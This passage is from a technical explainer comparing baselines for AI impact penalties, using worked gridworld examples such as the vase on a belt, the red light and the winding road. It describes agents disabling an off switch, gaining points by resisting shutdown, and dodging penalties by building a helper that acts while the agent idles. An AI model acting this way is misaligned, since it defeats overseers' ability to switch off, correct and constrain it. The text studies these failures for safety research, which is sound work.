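Suppose the agent earns 50 points for reaching the store and pays for the vase as before. With the door open, the wind breaks the vase at step 5 of 20. Ignoring the moment it takes to close the door, the totals are these:

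| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Never-activated or initial inaction | 50 − 32 = 18 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Starting state | 50 − 32 = 18 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2 points when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. Closing the door changes that prediction again, so the agent loses another 2 points instead of getting the first 2 back. Its total is 48 if it leaves the door open and 46 if it closes it, the same totals as for the vase on the belt. The rule that keeps the agent from putting the rescued vase back also keeps it from closing the door.

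A measure that counted only losses, without discounting, would not penalize closing the door. But the agent would gain nothing by closing it, and it could reach the store sooner by walking on.

Refunding the 2 points whenever the agent reverses a change it has made would bring back the original problem. The agent would net 50 points instead of 48 for closing the door, but it would also net 50 instead of 48 for putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

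The starting-state baseline handles both examples correctly, since the vase is intact at the start of each. Krakovna, posting as Vika, acknowledges this but rejects the baseline because it leads to interference, as in the sushi example.

### The point of the task and the means to it

Vika distinguishes the two examples by asking whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The purpose of taking the vase off the belt is to have an intact vase, so the agent should not undo that. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, and leaving it open may let in strangers or wind, so the agent should close it. Lindner and colleagues generalize this distinction, arguing that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something instrumental to the task and undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing the task.

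The agent can't tell which is which from the physical change alone. If its task had been to dust a shelf, it would have moved a vase only to clear the shelf, and it should put the vase back afterwards. The difference is why people wanted the task done. Lindner and colleagues point out that a task's consequences are often the reason for doing it, but that designers can rarely assign a reward to each one. In the conveyor belt example, the designer rewarded the agent for taking the vase off the belt but not for the vase staying intact.

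Many tasks produce some effects that people want to keep and others that they want undone. In an example discussed on AXRP (2021), an agent builds a nuclear power plant that also causes pollution. People want the agent to clean up the pollution and leave the plant running, but an initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to undo both.

### Krakovna's proposal

Vika proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and designing the task reward so that the agent gains nothing from undesirable offsetting. The agent would receive reward in every state where the task remains done. In the conveyor-belt example, it would earn points for each step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it.

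If we spread the 50 points over the 20 steps, the agent earns 2.5 points for each step with an intact vase. The penalty is still 2 points for each step on which the vase differs from the baseline.

| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 6 × 2.5 = 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Takes it off and keeps it safe | 20 × 2.5 = 50 | 32 | 18 |

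The agent now keeps the vase safe, but only if the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step. With a reward of 1 point per step, leaving the vase on the belt would net 4 points and keeping it safe would net −12, so the agent wouldn't rescue it.

Rewarding the agent for states also removes a different loophole. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in her first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward repeatedly. She fixed this by arranging the belt so that the agent can never catch up with a vase it has put back. The stepwise baseline would not have stopped the agent, because with our numbers each extra cycle earns 50 points and adds a penalty of only 4. Krakovna came to think that the reward function was badly designed, and that designers should use the reward function to prevent bad offsetting. On this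 view, the vase test is weaker evidence for the stepwise baseline than it had seemed in 2019.

For cases where the designer can't write such a reward function, Vika also suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline becomes what would happen if the agent did nothing from that moment on. The vase stays off the belt in that baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

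The agent would still have a reason to close the front door on its way to the store, since the baseline doesn't restart until it gets there. But if the door were still open when it arrived, the new baseline would include the open door. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, to catch effects that haven't happened yet.

This version assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer hasn't added small rewards to guide the agent. If the agent received a reward at every step, its baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline.

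### Restoring the Markov property

Returning to initial inaction also means losing the Markov property. Vika suggests two ways to restore it.

One is to pick a random state from the inaction rollout that begins at the start and use it as the baseline, so that the penalty no longer depends on the time step. A possible drawback is that the state may come from early in the rollout. In the sushi restaurant, it might be a state in which the customer has not yet eaten the meal, which would give the agent the same reason to take the plate away as the starting-state baseline does.

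The other is to calculate one penalty at the start, by comparing the outcome of the agent's whole policy with the outcome of doing nothing. A commenter objected that the penalty would depend on the complete policy, and didn't see how this would make ordinary learning methods easier to apply. Vika replied that the designer could choose a random number N, simulate the agent's policy and the inaction policy for N steps each, and compare the two resulting states. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens after a no-op.

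### Three objections and a partial reply

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is done.

A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other side effects. Suppose the agent can keep the vase safe only by jamming the conveyor belt, which adds another 2 points of penalty per step. If an intact vase earns 2.5 points per step, the agent won't jam the belt, because the total penalty of 4 exceeds the reward. But if the designer raised the reward to 5 points to be sure of preventing offsetting, the agent would jam the belt.

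Many tasks also have no end point. A chemical plant's controller might earn a reward for every tonne the plant produces, for as long as it runs. Restarting the baseline at each reward doesn't help much here either, because the rewards arrive almost continuously.

Their last objection is that the agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it keeps earning rewards after completing the task. Suppose people want to switch the agent off after step 10, which would end both its rewards and its penalties. If it receives a single reward of 50 for the rescue, it has nothing more to earn, and shutdown would let it avoid 20 points in penalties. If it instead receives 2.5 points per step, shutdown would make it lose 25 points in rewards while avoiding the same 20 in penalties, so it would gain 5 points by staying on.

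The off-switch results suggest a partial answer. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility left the switch alone when the penalty counted any change. Agents with these penalties also put the vase back, but the new reward function is supposed to prevent that. Krakovna and colleagues did not test the penalties with the new reward function, and a large enough reward for staying on could still outweigh the penalty for disabling the switch.

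Krakovna came closest to replying in her AXRP interview, a few months after Lindner and colleagues' paper. She accepted that her proposal requires more work on the reward function. The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this work was feasible for ambitious tasks. People want a cure for cancer because patients will live longer and do things with those extra years, and nobody can list all of that in a reward function. An agent rewarded for every day the cure exists could still reduce its penalty by making the cure impossible to use.

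Krakovna wasn't sure how to solve this, but suggested using information about human preferences or restarting the baseline when the task is complete. She said that this "all feels a bit hacky". She was more confident that the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice than she was about what should replace it.

### When people have come to rely on a change

Naiff and Goel's concern that people make decisions based on old changes also complicates the distinction between means and ends. Suppose a robot moves a fence to get a machine into a field. The moved fence is only a means, so the robot should put it back that evening. If it waits a year, the neighbour may have planted an orchard up to the new line. The initial inaction baseline still gives the robot a reason to move the fence back, and rewarding the completed task doesn't remove that reason, because the fence's position wasn't part of the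 task.

The problem could be worse for an agent that receives its impact penalty late. Naiff and Goel note that the agent may have already made large changes by then. An initial inaction baseline would then push it to reverse them as far as possible, without considering the harm this might do.

They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that window. The agent can still gain by undoing recent changes, but older changes become part of the baseline. They think some short-term offsetting is useful, and that even the undesirable kind may do little harm if it happens quickly.

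However, the window doesn't separate the two kinds of offsetting. With a window of ten steps, the agent closes the front door because that nets 50 points, compared with 38 for leaving it open. But it also still breaks the rescued vase, because putting it back nets 46 points, compared with 38 for keeping it.

### Telling the two kinds apart

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The designer marks the goal in the graph. Anything the goal causes counts as a consequence of the task, and the baseline should discourage the agent from undoing it, but the agent may undo everything else. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the baseline should protect its survival. The open door helps the agent reach the store, but reaching the store doesn't cause the door to be open, so the agent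 may close it. Lindner and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal state.

The power plant example is a problem for this proposal even though the plant has a clear goal. Running the plant produces both electricity and pollution, so using the graph would protect the pollution as well. Someone would still have to say which consequences people want.

Another option with the never-activated baseline is to compare worlds in which the task has the same result, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. For the conveyor belt, the baseline would be a world where nobody switched the agent on but the vase came off the belt anyway. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has no reason to put it back. For the trip to the store, the baseline would be a world where the shopping got done without the agent and the front door stayed closed, so the agent has a reason to close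 the door.

This comparison gives the right answer in both examples without a special reward function, but it depends on how the task could have succeeded without the agent. If an earthquake is the most likely way for a vase to come off the belt without the agent, the baseline includes earthquake damage. The approach therefore works better for tasks that chance or other people could plausibly have completed, such as choosing a stock in Armstrong and Levinstein's example, than for tasks that only the agent could do.

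## Delayed consequences of the agent's earlier actions

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase doesn't break until it hits the ground. An impact measure can penalize the agent when it drops the vase, based on a prediction that it will break, or later, when it does break. The timing matters because the agent may be able to catch the vase before it lands.

Suppose the agent drops a vase at step 1 of 10 and the vase breaks at step 4. The vase would have stayed whole if the agent had left it alone. As in the earlier examples, the agent loses 2 points for every step on which the vase's condition differs from the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, it instead loses 2 points for each action that changes whether the vase is predicted to break.

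| Baseline | Agent lets the vase break | Agent catches it at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-activated, initial inaction or starting state | 14 | 0 |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, any change | 2 | 4 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the agent receives no penalty until step 4, and then a 2-point penalty on each of seven steps. Catching the vase would avoid all 14 points, so the agent has a reason to catch it until it hits the ground.

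The stepwise baseline without rollouts never penalizes the breakage. At step 1, the vase is whole whether the agent drops it or holds on to it. At step 4, the vase breaks whatever the agent does, because it was already falling. With rollouts, the agent gets a 2-point penalty as soon as it drops the vase, and catching the vase doesn't remove that penalty. If the measure counts any change, the catch adds another 2 points.

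Penalizing damage only when it occurs also has a weakness, because the episode may end first. If the agent drops the vase at step 8 and it breaks three steps later, after the episode has ended, the agent receives no penalty under any of the baselines in the first row. An inaction rollout from the last step, which Vika recommends for her restarted baseline, would fix this.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's version of the never-activated baseline, the AI compares a forecast of the world in which it is running with a forecast of the world in which it was never activated. The first forecast covers everything the AI is going to do, including catching the vase if it plans to. An AI that plans to let the vase fall is therefore penalized in advance, while one that plans to catch it receives no penalty for the vase's condition.

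### What reachability already predicts

Some deviation measures account for delayed effects even without a rollout. If the agent cannot catch the falling vase, every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, so relative reachability penalizes the drop immediately.

The difficulty arises when the agent could still prevent the harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. The penalty for this action is small because the agent can lift the vase off until the last moment, which keeps states with a whole vase within reach. At the last moment, the agent does nothing. Doing nothing is also the baseline, so this step adds no penalty, and the vase breaks with almost no penalty overall.

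### Inaction rollouts

To catch such cases, the agent runs two inaction rollouts, in which it takes only no-ops. One starts from the state its action leads to, and the other from the state a no-op would have led to. In the first, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks, and in the second it stays where it was.

The designer still has to choose how to compare the two sequences of states. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single future step, step 9 in their experiments. This is easy to compute, and the length of the rollout did not affect their results as long as the relevant events had time to happen. But the comparison misses any disturbance that ends before the chosen step and anything that happens after it.

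Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps. Let V(s) be the value of state s for one goal, or the reachability of one particular state from s. Let I(s) be the state that follows s after one no-op, and I^k(s) the state after k no-ops. The rollout value is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V(I^k(s))

where k runs from 0 upwards. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so RV equals V if V never changes. The penalty then compares the rollout values of the two states instead of their present values.

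Nobody can add up infinitely many terms one by one, but in a deterministic environment the sum has a recursive form. First separate the term for the present state:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + (1 − γ) · Σ_{k≥1} γ^k · V(I^k(s))

Every term in the remaining sum contains at least one factor of γ. Taking one out, and counting from I(s) instead of s, gives

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · [(1 − γ) · Σ_{j≥0} γ^j · V(I^j(I(s)))]

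The expression in square brackets is the rollout value of I(s), so

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

The paper prints this as (1 − γ) · (V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))), which multiplies the second term by an extra 1 − γ and doesn't match the sum. If V is 1 in every state, RV should also be 1, but with γ = 0.9 the printed formula gives about 0.11. It would also multiply the weight of each further step by 0.09 instead of 0.9, so the agent would hardly look ahead. The paper gives the sum correctly, so this is probably a misprint. The recursion for plain unreachability has the same extra factor, and R where it should have 1 − R.

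With the correct version, a permanent loss of 1 that begins two steps from now counts as

(1 − γ) · (γ² + γ³ + …) = γ²

which is 0.81 when γ = 0.9. A loss that begins k steps from now counts as γ^k, so the discount factor decides how far ahead the agent looks. The table compares this with a single comparison nine steps ahead.

| Steps until a permanent loss of 1 | Single comparison at step 9 | Weighted average, γ = 0.9 | Weighted average, γ = 0.996 |
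|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.82 |

The weighted average also detects temporary effects. With γ = 0.9, a loss that starts two steps from now and lasts three steps counts as 0.22, whereas the comparison at step 9 gives 0. However, the formula averages over time before it takes the difference, so if an action makes a state easier to reach for a while and then impossible to reach, the early gain can cancel part of the later loss.

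The weighted average is closely related to the penalties an agent would receive later under the initial inaction baseline. Under that baseline, a permanent loss of 1 that begins in two steps leads to a penalty at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, those penalties, discounted to the present, add up to 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. The rollout applies a tenth of this, 0.81, immediately. The stepwise agent is in effect penalized in advance for what would happen if it never acted again. Preventing the damage would let an agent avoid the later penalties under initial inaction, but it doesn't undo the penalty the stepwise agent has already received.

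### The off switch

In Correction, one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. A yellow light appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and fails the task.

Turner and colleagues use a single auxiliary goal to show why AUP needs rollouts here. The goal gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is running. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch straight away has a Q-value of

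1 / (1 − γ) = 250

They give the Q-value of a no-op as γ / (1 − γ) = 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1. Compared with being off, which is worth 0, the penalty would be 250. (Strictly, the agent is also running during the step on which it waits, so both Q-values should arguably be 250 and the penalty 0. Either way, it is far too small to protect the switch.)

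The problem is that the Q-value of a no-op assumes the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. For almost any goal, the first thing to do is disable the switch. A rollout removes this assumption by simulating several no-ops in a row, after which the agent is off, and the penalty for disabling the switch reflects that shutdown.

These were the results of the full test, in which every penalized agent except the model-free one used rollouts:

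| Agent | Baseline | What the measure counts | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Stepwise inaction | Any change | Leaves it alone |
| AUP variant | Initial inaction | Any change | Leaves it alone |
| AUP variant | Starting state | Any change | Disables it |
| AUP variant | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Disables it |
| Model-free AUP | Stepwise inaction | Any change | Disables it |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Losses only | Disables it |
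| Ordinary Q-learning | None | Nothing | Disables it |

The two agents that counted only losses failed because an agent loses nothing by staying on. Model-free AUP and the starting-state variant left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but that isn't much of a success. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary Q-value to 0, so the agent's reward for finishing the task is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this reward is negative, so the agent has no reason to finish the task or to disable the switch.

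In the same environment, Krakovna and colleagues' starting-state agents left the switch alone. The researchers thought this was probably because the agent can't undo disabling it.

The results probably differ because the two studies counted the shutdown differently. Krakovna and colleagues' agents compared the present state with the starting state. If, say, half of all states have a working switch, disabling it makes those states unreachable, and relative reachability penalizes the agent by about 0.5 at every later step. Shutdown ends the episode, which stops the penalties. Turner and colleagues' agent looked ahead to step 9 and compared its auxiliary values there with those of the starting state. For the goal of staying on, the starting state already has a value of 250, because that value is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch. Disabling the switch therefore barely changes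 the value, while accepting shutdown lowers it from 250 to 0.

The success in Krakovna and colleagues' version thus depended partly on the episode ending at shutdown, so it is only weak support for using the starting state as a baseline. With initial inaction, their results for relative reachability and attainable utility agree with Turner and colleagues' in that only measures that counted any change protected the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues note that this pattern didn't hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also have no result for the stepwise baseline, because their recursion assumes a deterministic environment and this one wasn't deterministic.

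Neither study tested a baseline in which the agent was never switched on. In principle, that baseline seems well suited to the problem. The agent is off in the comparison world, so shutting it down should usually bring the two worlds closer, unless the agent leaves something half finished.

### The red light

Rollouts penalize the stepwise agent for a delayed effect, but they don't give it a reason to prevent one. In Vika's example, an agent drives along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward when it arrives. Once the car is moving, it keeps a constant speed, so it continues along the road during a no-op.

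| State | How the agent gets there | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Start | The car is standing at A |
| s₁ | Accelerates from s₀ | The car is moving towards a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing |
| s₂ | Does nothing in s₁ | The car has run the light and hit the pedestrian |
| s₃ | Does nothing in s₂ | The car has carried on towards B |
| s₄ | Brakes in s₁ | The car has stopped at the light |
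| s₅ | Accelerates from s₄ | The car is moving again, and the pedestrian is safe |

In s₀, the stepwise agent compares accelerating and then doing nothing with doing nothing from the start. The first rollout ends with an injured pedestrian and the second doesn't, so the agent receives a penalty for the accident when it accelerates. In s₁, the car is already on its way to the pedestrian, so the agent will hit them by default and receives no further penalty for doing so. Braking would change the predicted outcome, so a measure that counts any change would penalize the agent a second time.

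To check whether a heavier penalty would help, we can give the agent 50 points for reaching B and subtract 1 point if it stops on the way. We count the harm to the pedestrian as 1, multiply it by the weight β, and ignore the car's own position.

| Baseline | Stay at A | Run the light | Stop at the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, any change | 0 | 50 − β | 49 − 2β |
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 0 | 50 − β | 49 − β |
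| Initial inaction | 0 | 50 − 2β | 49 |

In the first two rows, running the light scores higher than stopping for every value of the weight β. If β is above 50, the agent prefers to stay at A, but no value of β makes it set out and then stop. A method that adjusts the weight during use, such as Overman and Bayati's, couldn't solve this by changing the weight alone.

Under initial inaction, the agent stops whenever β is above 0.5. The car never left A in that baseline, so the pedestrian is unharmed there regardless of what the agent has done since. The agent is penalized for the accident in both s₂ and s₃, and it can avoid both penalties by braking. The never-activated and starting-state baselines also give it a reason to brake, since the pedestrian is unharmed in those too. The open front door example has the same structure, and it led Krakovna and colleagues to recommend running the baseline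 from the start of the episode.

Tong and colleagues still chose the stepwise baseline in 2025 for two of its original advantages. It doesn't penalize an agent repeatedly for one action, and it never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. Both are real advantages, but together they lead to the accident. The agent is penalized for the harm only once, when it accelerates, and not for running the light, which consists of doing nothing.

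In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows a need for more information about what things mean to people, such as that a pedestrian dying is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should then determine how much each effect matters. Hitting a pedestrian removes far more options than startling a pigeon does. When another commenter pressed her about choices between people, pigeons and cats, she agreed that impact measures probably can't do without such information entirely. Her point about the baseline still holds, because even a deviation measure with perfect human values would give the stepwise agent no reason to brake.

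The stepwise baseline includes everything the agent has done so far. This stops the agent from undoing its good work, as in the rescued vase example, but it also removes the agent's reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion, as in the red light example.

### Letting the agent plan its next actions

Part of the problem is that the agent never acts again in an inaction rollout. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can leave the ground but can't prepare to land, so it may be penalized for a fall that would never have happened. The same problem arises with the car, where a careful driver who means to brake is penalized as much for accelerating as a careless one.

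Lindner and colleagues suggest basing the rollout on something other than inaction, such as the agent's current policy. The careful driver would then incur no penalty in s₀, because the prediction would include the braking. But if the agent reconsiders its plan in s₁, running the light still carries no penalty and stopping still loses a point. It could set out planning to stop, and then drive on. Armstrong made a related criticism under Vika's post, calling the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. When the agent sets out, hitting the pedestrian counts as an impact, but one step later it no longer does.

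Another option is Naiff and Goel's limited planning window. If the window covers the trip past the light, the agent compares its plan with staying parked, so it stops. Naiff and Goel warn that this misses delayed effects that occur after the window ends. For example, an agent with a ten-step window might loosen a pipe at step 9, causing water to reach the electrics at step 12. The floor is still dry when the first comparison ends, and the pipe is already loose when the next one begins, so the agent is never penalized for the flood.

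An inaction rollout at the end of each window would penalize the agent for leaving the pipe loose. But in the next window the loose pipe would be part of the baseline, so the agent would again have no reason to tighten it. A longer window makes this rarer but gives the agent more time in which it can gain by undoing work that people wanted.

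## What counts as doing nothing, and whether the agent can change it

The agent still compares its plan with doing nothing, however long the planning window is, and for some machines doing nothing is the most dangerous option. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any bend means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that takes the bend safely but spills the coffee is therefore not penalized for the spill.

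The weighted-average rollouts from the previous section let us put numbers on this. Take two auxiliary goals, one that needs a working car and one that needs a full cup. Each has a value of 1 while the thing it needs is intact and 0 afterwards. The bends are five steps apart, and γ = 0.9. If the agent takes a no-op at a bend, the car crashes, the coffee spills, and both rollout values are 0. If the agent steers, the rollout carries on with no-ops, so the car survives until the next bend and has a rollout value of

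1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

The penalty is the average over the two goals:

| At a bend | Car | Coffee | Penalty, any change | Penalty, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer and keep the coffee | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Steer and spill the coffee | 0.41 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the measure counts only losses, the spill adds no penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues describe. A measure that counts any change does worse, because it penalizes the agent for steering at every bend and halves that penalty if the agent spills the coffee. The penalty stays lower at later bends because a crash can't spill an empty cup. Over ten bends, the careful driver's penalty is 4.1, while a driver that spills the coffee at the first bend gets about 2.

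In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna called the repeated penalty for steering a general problem with inaction rollouts that still needs a solution. Turner also attributed the problem to the rollouts rather than the stepwise comparison. Comparing the two rollouts only at step 9, as Turner and colleagues did in their gridworlds, would remove the penalty here, since both rollouts have ended in a crash by then. But the coffee is also gone in both, so the spill would still go unpenalized.

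### Taking over a moving car

The initial inaction baseline works well in the winding road example if the car starts parked. The car in the baseline never leaves the garage, so the agent is penalized for a crash or a spilled cup but not for keeping the car on the road. Lindner and colleagues point out that the baseline fails when the agent takes over from a human driver partway through the trip. The car is then already moving in the starting state, and no-ops from that moment lead to a crash.

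| Baseline | Agent starts a parked car | Agent takes over a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Never-activated | Parked, or driven by a person | A person is still driving |
| Starting state | Parked | On the road, undamaged |
| Initial inaction | Parked | Crashed |
| Stepwise inaction, at a bend | Crashed | Crashed |

The never-activated baseline gives a sensible comparison in both columns, because nobody gives control of the car to an agent that isn't running. The starting-state baseline also includes an undamaged car, but it penalizes the agent for changes in the traffic.

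Naiff and Goel extend the problem to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but often unsafe for a machine that controls something continuously. Lindner and colleagues think researchers must find safe baselines for such tasks before they can use impact penalties in them.

A commenter asked Vika whether impact measures could distinguish good defaults from bad ones, since doing nothing and thereby killing someone feels different from doing nothing and not killing anyone. She answered that doing nothing is like never having been deployed, so a death in the meantime is not part of the agent's impact. This is a good answer if the agent's car never left the garage, but a poor one after a handover, when the human driver has let go of the wheel only because the agent was there to take it. As with the nurses who stopped making their rounds, the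 agent has changed what people do, even if it is now idle.

### The other driver

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind RLSP, argued in an online discussion with Krakovna that stepwise inaction doesn't match what people mean by impact. If the driver of an oncoming car did nothing from this moment on, as if asleep at the wheel, the car might collide with yours. Measured against that baseline, the driver has an enormous effect on you just by staying in lane, though few people would say so after an uneventful drive.

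Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline has problems and suggested using inaction from the start instead, which compares a driver with one who never left the garage. Shah doubted that this works for people. In reinforcement learning, inaction can start at the beginning of an episode, but a person's life has no such obvious starting point. And if the baseline assumed that other drivers had never left their garages, its roads would always be empty, so you would constantly feel an impact from being unable to drive at 120 miles per hour.

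Shah preferred to compare an agent's behaviour with what people had expected it to do. By this measure, a driver has an impact by swerving but not by staying in lane. Krakovna replied that an expectation is also a counterfactual, and that establishing it takes a lot of information from people. Even one person's expectations can conflict, since people who are surprised often think they should have seen it coming. Shah accepted that this baseline would be hard to code, and had offered it as an account of what feels impactful, not as a penalty. Shah suggested that there may be no natural baseline, because counterfactuals are hard.

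It would have another weakness if used as a penalty. If a delivery robot scrapes parked cars often enough, people will come to expect the scrapes, and the robot will no longer be penalized for them.

### Safer defaults

Another option is to keep the stepwise comparison but replace the no-op with a safer default. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. In the coffee example, suppose this default drives smoothly both at the comparison step and in the rollouts. The careful driver then gets a penalty of 0, the one that spills the coffee gets 0.5, and one that crashes gets 1. Those are the right results, but they admit that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

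The default also has to handle traffic lights and pedestrians. A policy that only follows the road would run the red light in Vika's example, so the baseline would again include the injured pedestrian. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a policy that they know to be safe, which takes time and isn't always possible. For driving, writing a policy that handles bends, lights and pedestrians would already involve building much of the driver.

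Turner suggested in the comments on Vika's post that designers could train a weaker policy and use it as the default in every state. The policy would capture what normally happens, and AUP would then improve on it. This removes the need for experts, but the weaker policy's mistakes become part of the baseline. If that policy clips the kerb at one bend in fifty, the agent can clip the kerb there without penalty, and a measure that counts any change penalises the agent for avoiding it. Designers can instead specify a default action for each state, as Overman and Bayati do, if somebody knows a safe one.

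Even with an ordinary no-op, the agent needs a way to predict what would happen if it did nothing. In later gridworlds, Krakovna and her colleagues let agents learn this by trying no-ops, and had them assume that nothing would change wherever they had not yet tried one. The results were similar to those with an exact model. An agent driving a car around a bend, however, would have to crash to learn what a no-op does there. Until then, it would assume that the car would stay still.

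### A default fixed by contract

Office software often has a cautious alternative to a risky action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses such alternatives to set prices. A null action, identified in the contract, only decides whether something counts as a side effect. To price the side effect, the contract names a "safe default" for each action: the least committing action that serves the same intent. The agent could save a draft instead of sending an email, or log a proposed change instead of deleting a database table. The price, or toll, is

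c(a) = ρ(loss after a) − ρ(loss after the safe default)

where ρ is a measure of risk. If the toll is negative, the agent pays nothing and receives no refund.

Suppose that paying an invoice directly carries a 2% chance of losing €10,000, and that drafting the payment for a person to approve cuts this to 0.2%. If ρ were the average loss, the toll would be 200 − 20 = €180. The paper's preferred ρ gives more weight to large losses:

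ρ(L) = (1/θ) · ln E[exp(θL)]

With the loss L in thousands of euros and θ = 0.2, the risk is 0.601 for the direct payment and 0.063 for the draft, so the toll is about €540.

The contract fixes each default in advance so that the operator can't wait to see the toll and then choose a riskier default to make the action look harmless by comparison. The agent follows the same continuation policy after both the action and its default, and that policy need not be inaction. This avoids the problem of the jumping agent that can't prepare to land. However, the toll depends on the choice of default, continuation policy and risk measure, and the paper doesn't claim that one choice is uniquely right. Calculating the toll also requires a model good enough to predict the losses after both the action and the default.

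A cautious default can still do harm. If the email warns of a gas leak, saving it as a draft could be disastrous. The exact toll for sending it is zero, because the default leads to a larger loss. But the system can't calculate exact tolls quickly enough, so it compares a cautious upper estimate with the agent's remaining budget. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the default or asks a person, so the warning may go unsent.

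The paper proves that the agent's total toll stays within its budget with high probability if the upper estimates are valid. It does not claim that tolls make an agent's behaviour better overall. An agent with no lower-toll alternative may refuse to act.

### No agent, or a human in charge

Marklund and colleagues don't need a safe no-op, because they describe the world without an agent separately. In their gridworld, that world is worth about 7.8, including 3.7 for improvements that people have yet to make. Doing nothing is harmful here, because the deployed agent has taken the place of the people who would have made those improvements. If it always chooses "stay", the state remains where it is and the agent scores 4.1.

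To measure the degree of harm, Marklund and colleagues add another reference point, the orthogonal value, which is what a course of events would be worth if it had no connection with human preferences. Formally, they use the random sequence of states that is independent of those preferences and has the shortest description as a computer program. In their example, someone has spent a long time building a city in Minecraft. The orthogonal value would be that of a world filled with random blocks, or only air.

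An agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · V_orthogonal + (1 − η) · V_baseline

where η runs from 0 to 1. The orthogonal value in the gridworld is 0. The agent that always stays is therefore catastrophic to degree 1 − 4.1/7.8 = 0.47. A robot that breaks a vase and brings the total down from 7.8 to 7.7 reaches only about 0.01.

Marklund and colleagues regard earlier reference values based on inaction as similar to their own, but the "stay" agent shows that the two can differ widely, even in their own example. They also mention Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 proposal for agents that can delegate any decision to a human, where the reference is the result an agent would get by always delegating. In the gridworld, this would also be worth 7.8, as long as people acted just as they would have without the agent. In a car, always delegating means giving back the wheel, which is safe while the driver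 is paying attention but no better than a no-op if the driver has fallen asleep.

These reference values require many more assumptions than an impact penalty does. The designer must have preferences they could express as a reward function, given enough time, and a probability distribution over what that function might be. The definition also makes sense only if the world without the agent is worth more than the orthogonal one.

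Marklund and colleagues' definition compares total values, so benefits can also cancel harm. An agent that adds 5 points of value and destroys 4 scores 8.8, above the baseline of 7.8. An impact measure would penalize it for the destruction. The definition is meant for judging, before anyone designs an agent, how badly the agent can be expected to do, not for telling it which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase.

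### A helper that does the work

A good default isn't enough if the agent can influence which states the formula compares. In a deterministic environment, if the agent's last action was a no-op, the actual state is identical to the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is zero under any deviation measure.

In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong describes an agent that builds a helper to pursue the task and from then on takes only no-ops. Because these match the stepwise baseline, they incur no penalty when the environment is deterministic. The helper can do whatever earns the most reward, provided that it leaves the agent free to go on doing nothing. If chance plays a part, the penalty is no longer exactly zero, but it then partly measures how random the environment is.

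A never-activated baseline doesn't shift this way. Suppose the helper, rather than the AI, buys up the steel mills. The chance of a price rise still goes from 0.70 to 0.99, and R is still 0.29. But a measure of what the agent itself can do might overlook a powerful helper.

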